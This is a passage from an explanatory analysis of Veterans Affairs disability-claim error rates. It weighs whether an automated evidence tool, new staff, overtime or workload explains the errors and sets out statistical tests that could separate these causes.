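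GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014) found that VA did not always follow accepted statistical practice when it measured accuracy. For example, it did not adjust its estimates for the way it sampled claims. VA revised its method in fiscal year 2015. It now aims for a margin of error of 5 percent over twelve months, according to the Veterans Benefits Administration. If that margin applies to the national claim-based rate, the improvement from 79 to 83 percent could be due to chance, though the national rate is probably more precise because it combines reviews from every office.

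Even a good sample is useful only if reviewers find the errors in it. An older inspector general's report, which the website GovForum reposted in 2025, concluded that VA's national review programme was not finding and fixing enough of the errors in claims. VA's reviewers may still be missing errors. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs the inspector general's evaluations and audits office, told NOTUS that her auditors find a higher error rate. She said VA uses a limited checklist, whereas her auditors look for any departure from policy or law.

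If VA's reviewers caught only two-thirds of the claims with errors, a published error rate of 17 percent would mean that about a quarter of claims had errors. The improvement since 2024 could still be real if the reviewers missed the same proportion in both years. Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' organisation, has asked the inspector general to examine how VA produces its error rates.

### Is automation causing the mistakes?

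Hogan (2026) linked automation to rising errors in veterans' claims in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, an investigation that Military Times published on 5 November. VA employees said that an automated tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes, which can cause errors in claims and delay or deny benefits.

Employees are good witnesses to the tool's mistakes because they see the sheet and the file side by side. Their accounts agree with the inspector general's earlier findings and with what Jason Anderson, the former rating official, told The War Horse. But individual employees cannot observe how the error rate changes across the department, or what it would have been without the tool.

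The number of claims with errors can also soar while VA's accuracy rate improves. If the share of claims with errors falls from 21 to 17 percent but VA completes at least 24 percent more claims, the number with errors still rises. VA completed more than 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, according to the American Legion. At an error rate of 17 percent, 3 million claims would include about half a million with at least one mistake.

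The harder question is how many of those mistakes the software caused. Several other things changed during the same years.

| Possible cause | When it changed | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | From December 2021, spreading by condition and office | Errors increase for a condition after VA adds it to the tool |
| New staff | More than 10,000 hires between 2021 and 2024 | Errors fall as the same people gain experience |
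| Mandatory overtime | May to October 2025, and again from December | Errors increase in those months |
| Workload | Record numbers of claims, with 2,400 fewer claims processors since January 2025 | Errors increase with an official's targets, with or without the tool |

The published rates fit several of these explanations. VA kept extending the tool while accuracy partly recovered, so automation alone is unlikely to have driven the trend. The tool could still have caused mistakes that more experienced staff then offset. Overtime stopped for only about two months in late 2025, and a three-month average would blur any effect.

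An agency cannot distinguish the causes by looking at its refusal rate either. According to internal data that NOTUS obtained, VA refused 35 percent of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39 percent in the last three months of 2025. Officials might refuse more claims because they are hurried or because their evidence sheets omit records. But the rate would also rise if the strongest claims under the PACT Act came in first, and the extra refusals could then be correct.

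A union-commissioned survey at the appeals board adds some support for workload as a cause. About 97 percent of the lawyers who answered said higher quotas had made errors more likely. They had an interest in lower quotas, which may have influenced their answers. They also draft appeal decisions, so the survey offers little evidence about first decisions or software.

VA would need error rates for claims that officials handled with the tool and for similar claims they handled without it. Cohen's letter asked for some of this information, including how many automated claims contained errors and whether staff found them before or after the decision. Those counts would not be enough without a comparison group, because VA chose which conditions to automate.

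Because VA rolled the tool out gradually, it can compare accuracy for conditions it has automated with accuracy for those it has not. If accuracy fell from 95 to 93 percent for the conditions automated in a given month, and from 95 to 94 percent for those not yet automated, the extra one-point fall would be an estimate of the tool's effect. However, VA first rolled the tool out widely for PACT Act conditions, whose legal rules had just changed, so officials might have made more mistakes on those claims even without the tool.

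A randomised test would avoid this problem. VA could withhold the evidence sheet from a random share of eligible claims, let officials search those files themselves, and have other officials check both groups without knowing which claims had the sheet. To detect a fall from 94 to 92 percent, VA would need roughly 2,600 conditions in each group, a tiny part of its annual work.

VA could vary the workload in the same test, since the two causes may reinforce each other. Debus told NOTUS that staff under pressure have an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve." If that is right, the sheet might do much more harm when officials have twenty minutes for each claim than when they have an hour.
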